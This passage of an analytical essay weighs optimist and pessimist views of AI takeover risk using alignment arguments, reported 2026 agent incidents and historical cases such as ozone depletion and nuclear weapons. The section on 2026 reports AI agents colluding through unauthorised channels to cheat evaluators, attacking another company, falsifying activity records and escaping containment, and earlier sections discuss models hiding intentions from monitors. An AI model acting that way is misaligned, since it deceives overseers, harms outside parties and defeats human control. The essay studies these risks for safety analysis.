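Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, took up that second difficulty. Karnofsky (2022), in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, gives four reasons why a system that passes its tests might still be unsafe:

- It may have learned to hide what it does, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping.
- It may behave well only while people hold power over it. King Lear learned how two of his daughters would treat him after he had given them his kingdom.
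- It may be too simple to show the behaviour that matters, as mice can be poor substitutes for human patients.
- Later systems may go so far beyond human ability that nothing anyone has studied resembles them.

He also had three hopes. Researchers might learn to read a system's aims from its internal workings, and he gave a basic version of this around a 50% chance if transformative AI was less than a decade away. Developers might build AI with deliberate limits, such as a system whose goals extend only a few hours ahead, so that it would gain nothing from a long deception. They might also have AI systems criticise and supervise one another.

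None of these is a complete answer. Rejecting models whose internal workings look bad could favour models that only look good, as training against a detector could. Karnofsky expected limited systems to fall behind unlimited ones eventually, so the hope is that the limited systems do enough alignment research before then. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

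*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, by an alignment researcher, rejects the sharp division into Before and After because capabilities have grown continuously so far and models reach human level at different skills at different times. In this version of the story, there are many generations of Bob, who starts as an intern, becomes a manager and then perhaps mayor of a real town, with real power at each stage. For nobody to notice a problem, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The author finds this highly unlikely and expects increasingly large failures along the way. People might explain those failures away, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

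One commenter replied that gradual change doesn't remove the difference between a failure people can study and one that kills them. Another made the objection more exact by supposing that models above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study dishonest models only below the first level, where the models are bad at hiding their intentions, but their methods would have to work all the way up to the second.

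The two pictures lead to very different odds. If developers had an independent 20% chance of catching each generation of dishonest models, they would have an 89% chance of catching at least one in ten generations. If dishonest models became undetectable after the third generation, the chance would be 49%, and waiting for more generations wouldn't raise it.

### Handing the work to AI

Some researchers hope that AI itself will do most of the work of alignment, and Carlsmith gives automated alignment research a large role in his later series of essays. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes one version of this plan, in which each system aligns a slightly more capable successor. The essay also describes a more demanding version, in which developers first build a system of roughly human ability that they could trust with unlimited power. It calls this the "god emperor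 test" and admits that most people would fail it. One of the author's college friends, who was seemingly kind, said that if he could, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The chain of successors demands less of the first system, because that system would have no more power than it had in training.

The plan's main attraction is the amount of research it would produce. Ten thousand copies of an excellent researcher, each working at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. But each copy would have only ten years of thinking time, so the plan helps less with problems that must be solved one step at a time. The essay accepts that this might matter, and suggests that the AI systems could help arrange a short pause if they needed more time.

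A weaker system also needs some way to judge a stronger one. The essay suggests that the weaker system could collect difficult forecasting questions about past events, withhold the outcomes, and grade the stronger system's predictions. Many copies of the weaker system could also work together to check a single stronger one. The first method suits questions whose outcomes are already known, which don't include whether a new kind of model would stay obedient if it could take over.

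In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI of merely human ability couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust until the problem had been solved. The essay answers that a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher could collectively outperform any genius, and asks why they would suddenly want to take over. But this still requires the first researcher to be trustworthy.

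Errors could also build up along the chain. If each system had a 95% chance of passing good alignment on to its successor, good alignment would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten handovers. But the essay predicts that partly aligned systems will repair the faults they inherit, making later systems easier to trust. Which outcome occurs depends on whether a slightly misaligned system would report its own misalignment or preserve it.

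### How alike the two systems are

Christiano, Karnofsky and their critics disagree about how closely the last safe system will resemble the first dangerous one. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree about every model that exists today, and also agree that developers have a 95% chance of aligning the last safe system. The optimist thinks the same methods have a 90% chance of working on the first dangerous one, which puts the overall chance of success at 86%. The pessimist thinks they have a 30% chance, which puts it at 29%.

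Developers can limit the difference in ability by moving in small steps, but small steps don't ensure that the difference in opportunity is also small. A party that goes from 49% to 51% of the seats in a parliament has hardly grown, but it can now govern alone. Likewise, a modest improvement might make an AI able to win a conflict with people and give it a new reason to try.

However, the opportunity for a takeover may also come gradually. A misaligned model that expects its developers to replace it soon has a reason to attempt a takeover early, even at poor odds, and that attempt would warn people. It would have less reason to hurry if it were content to leave the attempt to a later model with similar aims.

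Researchers interpret the evidence so far very differently. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment could still be about as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence rules this out.

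Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to proceed without settling the question. Its author thinks developers can work out how to catch and fix misaligned models even if they can't solve alignment, much as bumpers on a bowling lane let a bad throw reach the pins. The events of 2026 gave some evidence of how well developers catch and fix such models.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks in environments meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of the agents managed to communicate through an unauthorised message board, which they used to help one another cheat. They soon had a method that produced the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers that came from cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data,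 mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed these events for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, a safety group. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Some agents had ended their own runs early to collect information for the others. Some had also falsified records of their activity, and more than 7% of transcripts contained false outputs, according to Greenblatt's summary. The false outputs the investigators saw were all obvious tests, and agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

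Carlsmith had hoped that developers could stop AI agents from coordinating by denying them private channels, but these agents made their own. One agent's message board drew in more than 50 others within hours, which is also a concern for the handover plan because it would rely on thousands of copies working together.

OpenAI's July attack was the largest of several failures that year. The table sets them beside the companies' responses.

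| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From May | OpenAI's agents use unauthorised message boards during training |
| July 7–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, beginning in April |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run |
| September 16 | OpenAI discloses six more cases of misbehaviour, the earliest from October 2025 |
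| September 20 | An OpenAI research model gets out of a restricted training environment, and OpenAI pauses training again |
| October 23 | OpenAI describes stronger containment and the return to frontier training |
| November 18 | OpenAI sets out new rules for training and release, and confirms that it has held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra |

Visibility was the weakest in 2026 of the five conditions that let engineers learn from earlier accidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't conclude until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. Its staff knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but the company didn't disclose the takeover,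 because it didn't consider it a security incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

Delay matters more for AI than it did for airliners because AI systems change so quickly. The discussion of *A non-review* uses a rough estimate that the length of the tasks AI can do quadruples each year. At that rate, task length grows by about 26% in the two months from the first message boards to the attack, and by a factor of 3.6 in the eleven months between the October 2025 case and its disclosure.

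People survived all of these failures and could usually find their causes. OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' step-by-step reasoning, so they could read why agents had joined the attack. Few accident investigators have had such evidence, but getting it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits from the company. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, and that it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

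Tracing also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this monitorability. A monitor can more easily catch a model that writes in its reasoning that it plans to cheat than one that leaves the plan out. OpenAI now tests for monitorability during training and before release.

AI's greatest advantage over the Space Shuttle is that developers can run the same model thousands of times and test a correction within days. After incidents with a model that worked on tasks for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into tests. It found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. Trial and error worked here as optimists say it should, but OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and a correction that works for one model may not work for the next.

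Companies did have a reason to act, and acting was expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter rules caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, presumably cost much more. But much of this followed a public attack on another company. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements rather than leaving the rules voluntary.

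### Corrected in time or found too late

An optimist can read the year as a success. Agents misbehaved while they were still too weak to do lasting damage, outsiders investigated, and OpenAI stopped training twice and rebuilt its safeguards. For example, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the emergency stop had failed in September. By November, OpenAI had a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI had also begun to train its frontier models with no live internet access.

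A pessimist can point out that the failures grew. In October 2025, one OpenAI model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. In April 2026, a group of agents used the internet to share files with one another despite instructions to work locally. By July, hundreds of agents were attacking another company. The September escape came after OpenAI had tightened its controls and resumed training. Similarly, the second Comet broke up after engineers had fixed what they suspected was wrong with the first.

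Neither sequence measures how often models misbehave. Companies ran more agents for longer in 2026 and looked harder for misbehaviour, so they would have found more of it even if models hadn't become worse. OpenAI warned that its case reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

The year's events support the prediction that people will see failures of growing size well before a catastrophe. They count against anyone who expected AI to look safe until the end, though Yudkowsky did not claim it would. They also support his worry that companies will keep building stronger systems while still fixing the last ones. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed".

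The year's events are much weaker evidence about whether the lessons will apply to a system that could take over. The July agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program, not people. Developers have shown that they can eventually catch agents that make little effort to hide from people, but nobody knows how many they would catch if the agents tried to hide.

### Arguing for safety in advance

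On September 28, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should instead have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

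Trial and error lets a company run a system until something goes wrong, but a safety case requires it to explain beforehand why nothing will go badly wrong and what evidence supports each part of the explanation. Anthropic has written that a safety case should ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system.

OpenAI's first guidelines are mostly based on lessons from 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should penalise models that exploit their training environments, keep records that agents can't alter, and use monitoring that automatically pauses a run. They should also measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop the run if the rate passes a set threshold. The programs that grade a model shouldn't see its reasoning, since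 a model that earned rewards for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its plans. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of models inside or outside the company.

The dispute about the first critical try also affects safety cases. Much of the evidence for a new model has to come from older models or from tests in safe conditions, so the case needs a premise that these are similar enough for the evidence to apply. A long enough run of trials without a failure can show that failures are rare, but only in trials of the same kind. If a model behaves differently once it has a real chance to take over, even a million clean trials without that chance would not reveal it. A written case helps because developers have to state this premise openly, and reviewers can ask what supports it.

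*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI still calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

By November, OpenAI had nevertheless introduced them into its own process. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The Shuttle managers' estimates are a reason to want outside reviewers too. The 2024 paper noted that developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review such cases properly.

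## The record of past new risks that were managed

Engineers made airliners safe by learning from crashes. Societies have also contained some new dangers with rules, treaties or restraint, occasionally before anyone was hurt. Optimists cite these cases too. The cases matter for the first critical try with AI because people who act on a warning don't need to learn from a survivable failure first.

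A case supports the optimists less if the danger wasn't real, because the absence of harm is then weak evidence that people could have contained it.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result into living *E. coli*, but decided not to after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. A year later Herbert Boyer described a method that made such combinations much easier. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg called for a voluntary pause in some experiments.

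*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that scientists universally observed the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

Nobody had a clear set of past cases to reason from. Some scientists worked through what might happen if gut bacteria changed worldwide, while Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would eliminate the new organisms. Those involved often called the concerns speculative. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind.

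The dangers turned out to be "close to non-existent", in Grace's words, and regulators relaxed the guidelines. The warning could still have been reasonable, since a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify a short pause. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

But because the danger wasn't real, nobody found out whether the precautions would have worked. One precaution was to use a strain of *E. coli* that supposedly couldn't survive outside a laboratory, but it was hardier than its makers believed. Grace also considers a dangerous organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would prevent half the harm if the organism gave people a stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilisation.

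The conference also left out biological weapons, so the scientists' restraint applied only to accidents. In the same years the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

### The ozone layer

Manufacturers liked CFCs, the chemicals that replaced ammonia in refrigerators, because they don't burn, poison people or react with much. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happened to CFCs after release. The amount in the lower atmosphere roughly matched the total ever made, so very little was breaking down. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, so rain doesn't remove them, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere can't split them.

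Molina and Rowland concluded that CFCs would drift upwards for decades until, 20 to 40 kilometres up, ultraviolet light broke them apart and freed chlorine atoms. Two reactions would then follow:

1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
2. The product meets a loose oxygen atom and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can destroy more ozone. A single atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to Columbia University. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFC production at the 1972 rate would eventually release chlorine about as fast as high-flying aircraft might release nitric oxide. Other scientists had estimated that this much nitric oxide would destroy 6% of the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland also warned that the damage would keep growing for some time after anyone noticed it, and that recovery might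 take as long as CFCs last in the atmosphere, which they put at 40 to 150 years.

Molina and Rowland reached this inside view before anyone had observed CFCs destroying ozone. An outside view could easily have been reassuring, because CFCs were among the safest industrial chemicals by the usual tests, and no household product had damaged the whole atmosphere before.

Governments acted on the model to some extent. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978. But estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 16% in 1979 and at 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

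The model had not predicted this ozone hole. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and had written that essentially nothing was known about reactions on particles. As Adevărul's *Gaura din stratul de ozon de deasupra Antarcticii* (2026) explains, cloud particles contribute to the destruction. The model was therefore right about the cause but missed where the damage would be worst and how quickly it would come. The reactions it left out made the danger greater, whereas people often treat a model's uncertainty as a reason to worry less.

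According to *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), governments adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed to control CFCs in September 1987. The second agreement, the Montreal Protocol, initially required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments banned them, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996.

The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis* reports that about 10% of the upper ozone layer had been lost by the late 1990s, and that countries have since phased out almost 99% of the substances responsible. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world, so full recovery would come more than 90 years after the first warning.

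The ozone layer's recovery is also uneven. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, but The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that unusual winds made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years. It could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had not declined since 2000.

The treaty also has a loophole for chemicals that manufacturers use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could delay it by up to ten years.

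Optimists can fairly count the response to ozone depletion as a success, but it also counts against dismissing pessimists because they rely on a model. A mechanistic model was right about ozone, and people avoided much worse damage because governments took it seriously.

The pessimists' model of AI doesn't necessarily deserve the same trust as the chemists' model of ozone depletion. Chemists could measure the reaction rates in a laboratory, and within a few years they had sent instruments into the stratosphere and found chlorine monoxide, the product of the first reaction. Pessimists have no comparable measurement for their claim that a capable system would turn on its developers once it could win. The decision was also easier for governments than it may seem, because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes instead.

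### The year-2000 fault

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would have treated the year 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations did nothing until the 1990s. Anyone could check his warning without a theory, by reading the code or setting a computer's clock forward.

By common estimates, companies and governments spent about $300 billion on Y2K repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The United States couldn't process images from some spy satellites for several hours, and a faulty program in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

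People still argue whether the money was well spent. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy started late, spent much less and had few problems. Defenders answer that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Both sides are probably partly right, in that the fault was real and some of the spending was unnecessary. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), which examined 20 efforts to deal with future problems, judged this problem easy to address even at short notice.

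### Nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery that uranium atoms could split. He patented the idea and arranged for the British navy to keep the patent secret. In 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing results on uranium, but a French team published anyway. He then helped persuade the United States to start work on a bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. AI Impacts gave his efforts a higher score for foresight than any of the 20 cases in its survey, but they didn't prevent the danger he foresaw. In 1945 two atomic bombs killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

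Later attempts to control nuclear weapons did better. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. No country has used one in war since 1945.

There have been several near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under pressure from American warships considered firing a nuclear torpedo. By most accounts, a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the report was false.

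The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence of good management, although an optimist can say that in each case somebody noticed the mistake in time. If every year since the first Soviet test in 1949 had carried a 1% risk of nuclear war, there would still have been a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Szilard's danger also remains, since countries have limited how many of them own the weapons but have not removed the weapons.

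### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound made car engines run more smoothly. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public as well. He had a long record to draw on, because doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous.

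Manufacturers stopped selling leaded petrol for about a year, until a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The committee recommended more research, which the industry largely paid for. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The United States began cutting lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that cars needed to meet new pollution limits. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

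McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered Americans' IQ by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average. As with asbestos, people had good evidence of the danger early on, but companies profited from the product while others suffered the harm.

### What distorts the count

Even a careful list of cases can mislead, because of what people are able to observe and what they remember.

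The most obvious gap in the record is human extinction, which nobody can look back on. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes of that kind happen. Suppose that each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors after many periods will typically find that eruptions happened in about one period in 11. If they take that as the true rate, their estimate is 5.5 times too low.

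Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this overlooks survival itself as evidence. In a made-up example, survivors look back on 22 periods and find two eruptions. Among survivors, so few eruptions are about 15 times more likely if the chance per period is 1 in 2 than if it is 1 in 11. But the chance of surviving all 22 periods is only about two in a million at the higher rate, compared with 15% at the lower one. Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1, the same ratio as if the survivors had been counting events that don't affect survival, such as coin tosses.

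Thomas argues that people's survival is informative about the risks they faced, even though they could not have observed their own extinction. To explain why the opposite view is tempting, Thomas describes a man who studies ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. If the man chose them because they were 100, their age is no evidence about the diet. If he had chosen them at random when they were young and all ten reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

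Ćirković and his co-authors argue that the record makes extinction look less likely than it is, while Thomas argues that it has no such bias. Thomas seems to have the better argument, but it gives optimists limited support because his result requires a long record of similar events. People have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years and have had few other technologies that might kill everyone, so surviving until now rules out only very high risks.

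Another distortion is that a warning looks like a false alarm if people heed it in time. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, Molina and Rowland might now have a reputation for exaggerating. Suppose four of ten warnings are false, people act on three of the real ones in time, and they ignore the other three. Someone who counts a warning as right only if the harm occurred will conclude that three of the ten were right, when six were.

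Someone else may make the opposite mistake and count all seven quiet outcomes as successes, although four of them required no response and people managed only three of the six real dangers. Both observers are correct that harm followed three of the ten warnings. But that rate depends on people having responded. If people relax because of it, they should expect harm from six in ten, so the rate makes doing nothing about a new warning look safer than it is.

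The cases people remember are also not a random sample. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" event that people hold up as a model. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace studied the conference because people sometimes cite it as a success and MIRI wanted to check that story. Grace found that the scientists' main actions largely achieved their immediate goals, but added that this might be expected of actions "chosen after the fact for being important".

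A list of famous successes can leave out failures such as antibiotic resistance, which makes people look better at managing new risks than they are. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that people who took too little penicillin could make bacteria resistant to it, and resistant infections now kill more than a million people a year. People also tend to forget predictions of disaster that came to nothing, and leaving those out makes warnings look too reliable. The direction of the bias therefore depends on who compiles the list. The lists that optimists use in the AI debate contain mostly successes, so they probably understate the danger.

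AI Impacts partly avoided this by looking for cases that resembled AI risk, whatever their outcome. It collected them through web searches, friends and a reward for good suggestions, and one researcher spent about half an hour on each. The cases included *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's mistaken 1968 forecast of mass famine. AI Impacts found no clear example of people tackling a severe and complex problem decades ahead without scientific support, similar past problems or feedback on their progress.

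### Whether people respond or the danger is small

The table sets each warning beside the response to it.

| Case | Basis of the warning | Time from warning to control | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Reasoning about possible organisms | 3 years, from the first public concern in 1973 to the US guidelines in 1976 | Hardly, for accidents |
| Ozone layer | A mechanistic model | 13 years to a treaty, 22 to an end of most production in rich countries | Yes, and partly worse than predicted |
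| Year-2000 fault | Reading the code | 28 years, with most of the work in the last five | Yes, though people dispute its size |
| Nuclear weapons | Physics | 35 years from Szilard's idea to a treaty that limits their spread | Yes, and it remains |
| Leaded petrol | Known effects of lead | 71 years in the United States, 96 worldwide | Yes |

An optimist could conclude from such a record either that new dangers usually turn out to be small or that people usually deal with them. These cases give little support to the first conclusion, because four of the five dangers were real. Five cases chosen for their interest can't show how often warnings are right, but they show that a danger can be real even if the only evidence for it at first is a theory.

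These cases give more support to the second. People responded in every case, sometimes before much harm was done. The American ban on aerosols and the pause in DNA experiments count against the pessimistic view that nobody will restrain a profitable or exciting technology because of an argument. But the pause lasted only seven months and delayed a limited set of experiments. Where a response threatened a large industry or a country's military power, people generally took decades to act and did so after the harm was visible.

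In the cases AI Impacts studied, people usually had plenty of feedback. AI Impacts saw two ways to interpret this. Feedback may be common, in which case AI researchers can expect it too, or AI may be unusual in providing so little. The incidents of 2026 support the first interpretation for today's systems, but they don't show whether it holds for a system that could take over.

None of these responses was complete. Governments exempted some ozone-destroying chemicals, and nine countries still have nuclear weapons. A partial response is still very useful against many dangers. For example, halving the lead in petrol prevents roughly half the poisoning. Partial measures are similarly useful against AI harms that grow with use, such as fraud or bad advice. They help much less against a single irreversible failure, because halving the risk from each new system may only delay the catastrophe if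 companies keep building more systems.

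## Which reference class AI belongs to and what probability each gives

The history of airliners, CFCs and nuclear weapons is a guide to AI only if AI resembles them. An optimist who cites it has already put AI in a class of dangerous things that people learned to manage. A pessimist can put AI in another class, such as species that displaced older ones, and reach a much higher estimate of the risk from undisputed facts.

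### Six rival classes

Optimists usually choose earlier powerful technologies as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and others add nuclear power or biotechnology. Some technologies have killed many people, but none has caused human extinction.

Pessimists often choose the arrival of a more capable species as the reference class. Bostrom pointed out that gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. He argued that our fate could likewise come to depend on machines with better minds.

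In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with engineering problems in which mistakes are hard to correct. Engineers can't reach a space probe to repair it. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric, a mistake that would have been easy to fix on the ground. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction can grow faster than operators can respond, as it did at Chernobyl in 1986. In computer security, attackers search for the rare input that the designers never considered. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI combines these difficulties.

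Failure rates vary widely within this class. NASA has tried to land ten spacecraft on Mars, not counting two small probes that travelled with one of them, and succeeded nine times. The Soviet Union sent four landers in the early 1970s, and none returned useful data from the surface. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five of the more than 600 power reactors that have operated, which is under 1%. Nearly every large program has some flaw that an attacker can use. A forecaster could therefore get 1%, 10% or almost 100%, depending on which examples they chose. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples mainly to explain why such problems are hard, which doesn't require a rate.

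Other writers compare AI with corporations and states, which combine many minds and can do things that no individual can. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as very old, very slow AIs. People already live among these powerful agents and most are not killed by them, although corporations and states often pursue aims that few of their members would have chosen.

Hanson's reference class is jumps in economic growth. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, reports that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years and now doubles about every 15 years, roughly 60 times as fast. *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes the article as saying that each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks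 and three months. (The projection that Yudkowsky disputed was faster still, at a week or two.) This is an estimate of speed rather than danger. Humanity survived the earlier jumps, but farmers took most of the hunters' land, so optimists and pessimists could both cite this history.

In 2010 a forum writer called taw put belief in the "singularity" in the same reference class as beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. The singularity here means a transformation of the world by machines cleverer than people. According to Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, taw gave such beliefs a success rate of 0% and thought people should dismiss belief in the singularity out of hand.

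Readers answered that the industrial revolution did produce a new world. In taw's defence, the class consists of predictions rather than events, and hardly anyone predicted the industrial revolution. But a record of failed predictions is only a reason to distrust the people who make them, because the danger from AI doesn't depend on what anyone has predicted.

### Freitas-Groff's estimates

In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff turned several of these comparisons into probabilities in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He believed nobody had tried this before, called the work rough and non-academic, and offered the results as starting points for people to adjust after considering other arguments.

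Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction and the share of resources otherwise available to people that such an AI would control. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between the two. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, because people could survive but lose power permanently. Control is broader, because an AI could control many resources and use them to people's benefit.

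The table gives his estimates for the first 50 years of superhuman AI. Each class average is an ordinary weighted average of the individual estimates in that class.

| Class | What he counted | Highest extinction estimate | Average extinction estimate | Average estimate of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Extinctions after humans or introduced mammals arrived; land and living matter that people use | 67% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
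| Earlier inventions | Inventions that could have seemed threatening; inventions that transformed the world | 6.3% | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Faulty products | Recalls of cars and meat, withdrawn drugs | 58.5% | 2.3% | None |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents; work that AI could automate | 0.10% | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Known extinction threats | Bioterrorism, asteroids, exploding stars and others | 0.056% | 0.005% | None |
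| Corporations and states | Shares of spending, assets and employment | None | None | 20% |

Some of these figures are proxies. The product figures are rates of serious defects, which almost never kill anyone. The control figure for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world. For AI systems so far, Freitas-Groff had to extrapolate from at most a few dozen deaths to eight billion, and he thought the result was almost no evidence about extinction.

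He combined the classes in different ways and got a chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For AI control of human resources, he got 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He concluded that people can worry about AI without relying on speculation, but that most reference classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom. He later wrote that his own final estimates were higher than these starting points.

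The figures depend on several judgement calls, including how fast AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to drive other species to extinction, so an AI that moved at the same speed would do almost nothing in 50 years. But if its effects depended on how much computation it had done, 50 years would be long enough for it to match all the computation human brains did over those millennia. Freitas-Groff gave each assumption half the weight, which roughly halves the 50-year figures that come from human history.

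He gave the most weight to the species reference class, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest, because he found those two more informative. He expected the probability from known threats to be too low, since an asteroid doesn't seek out survivors, as an AI might.

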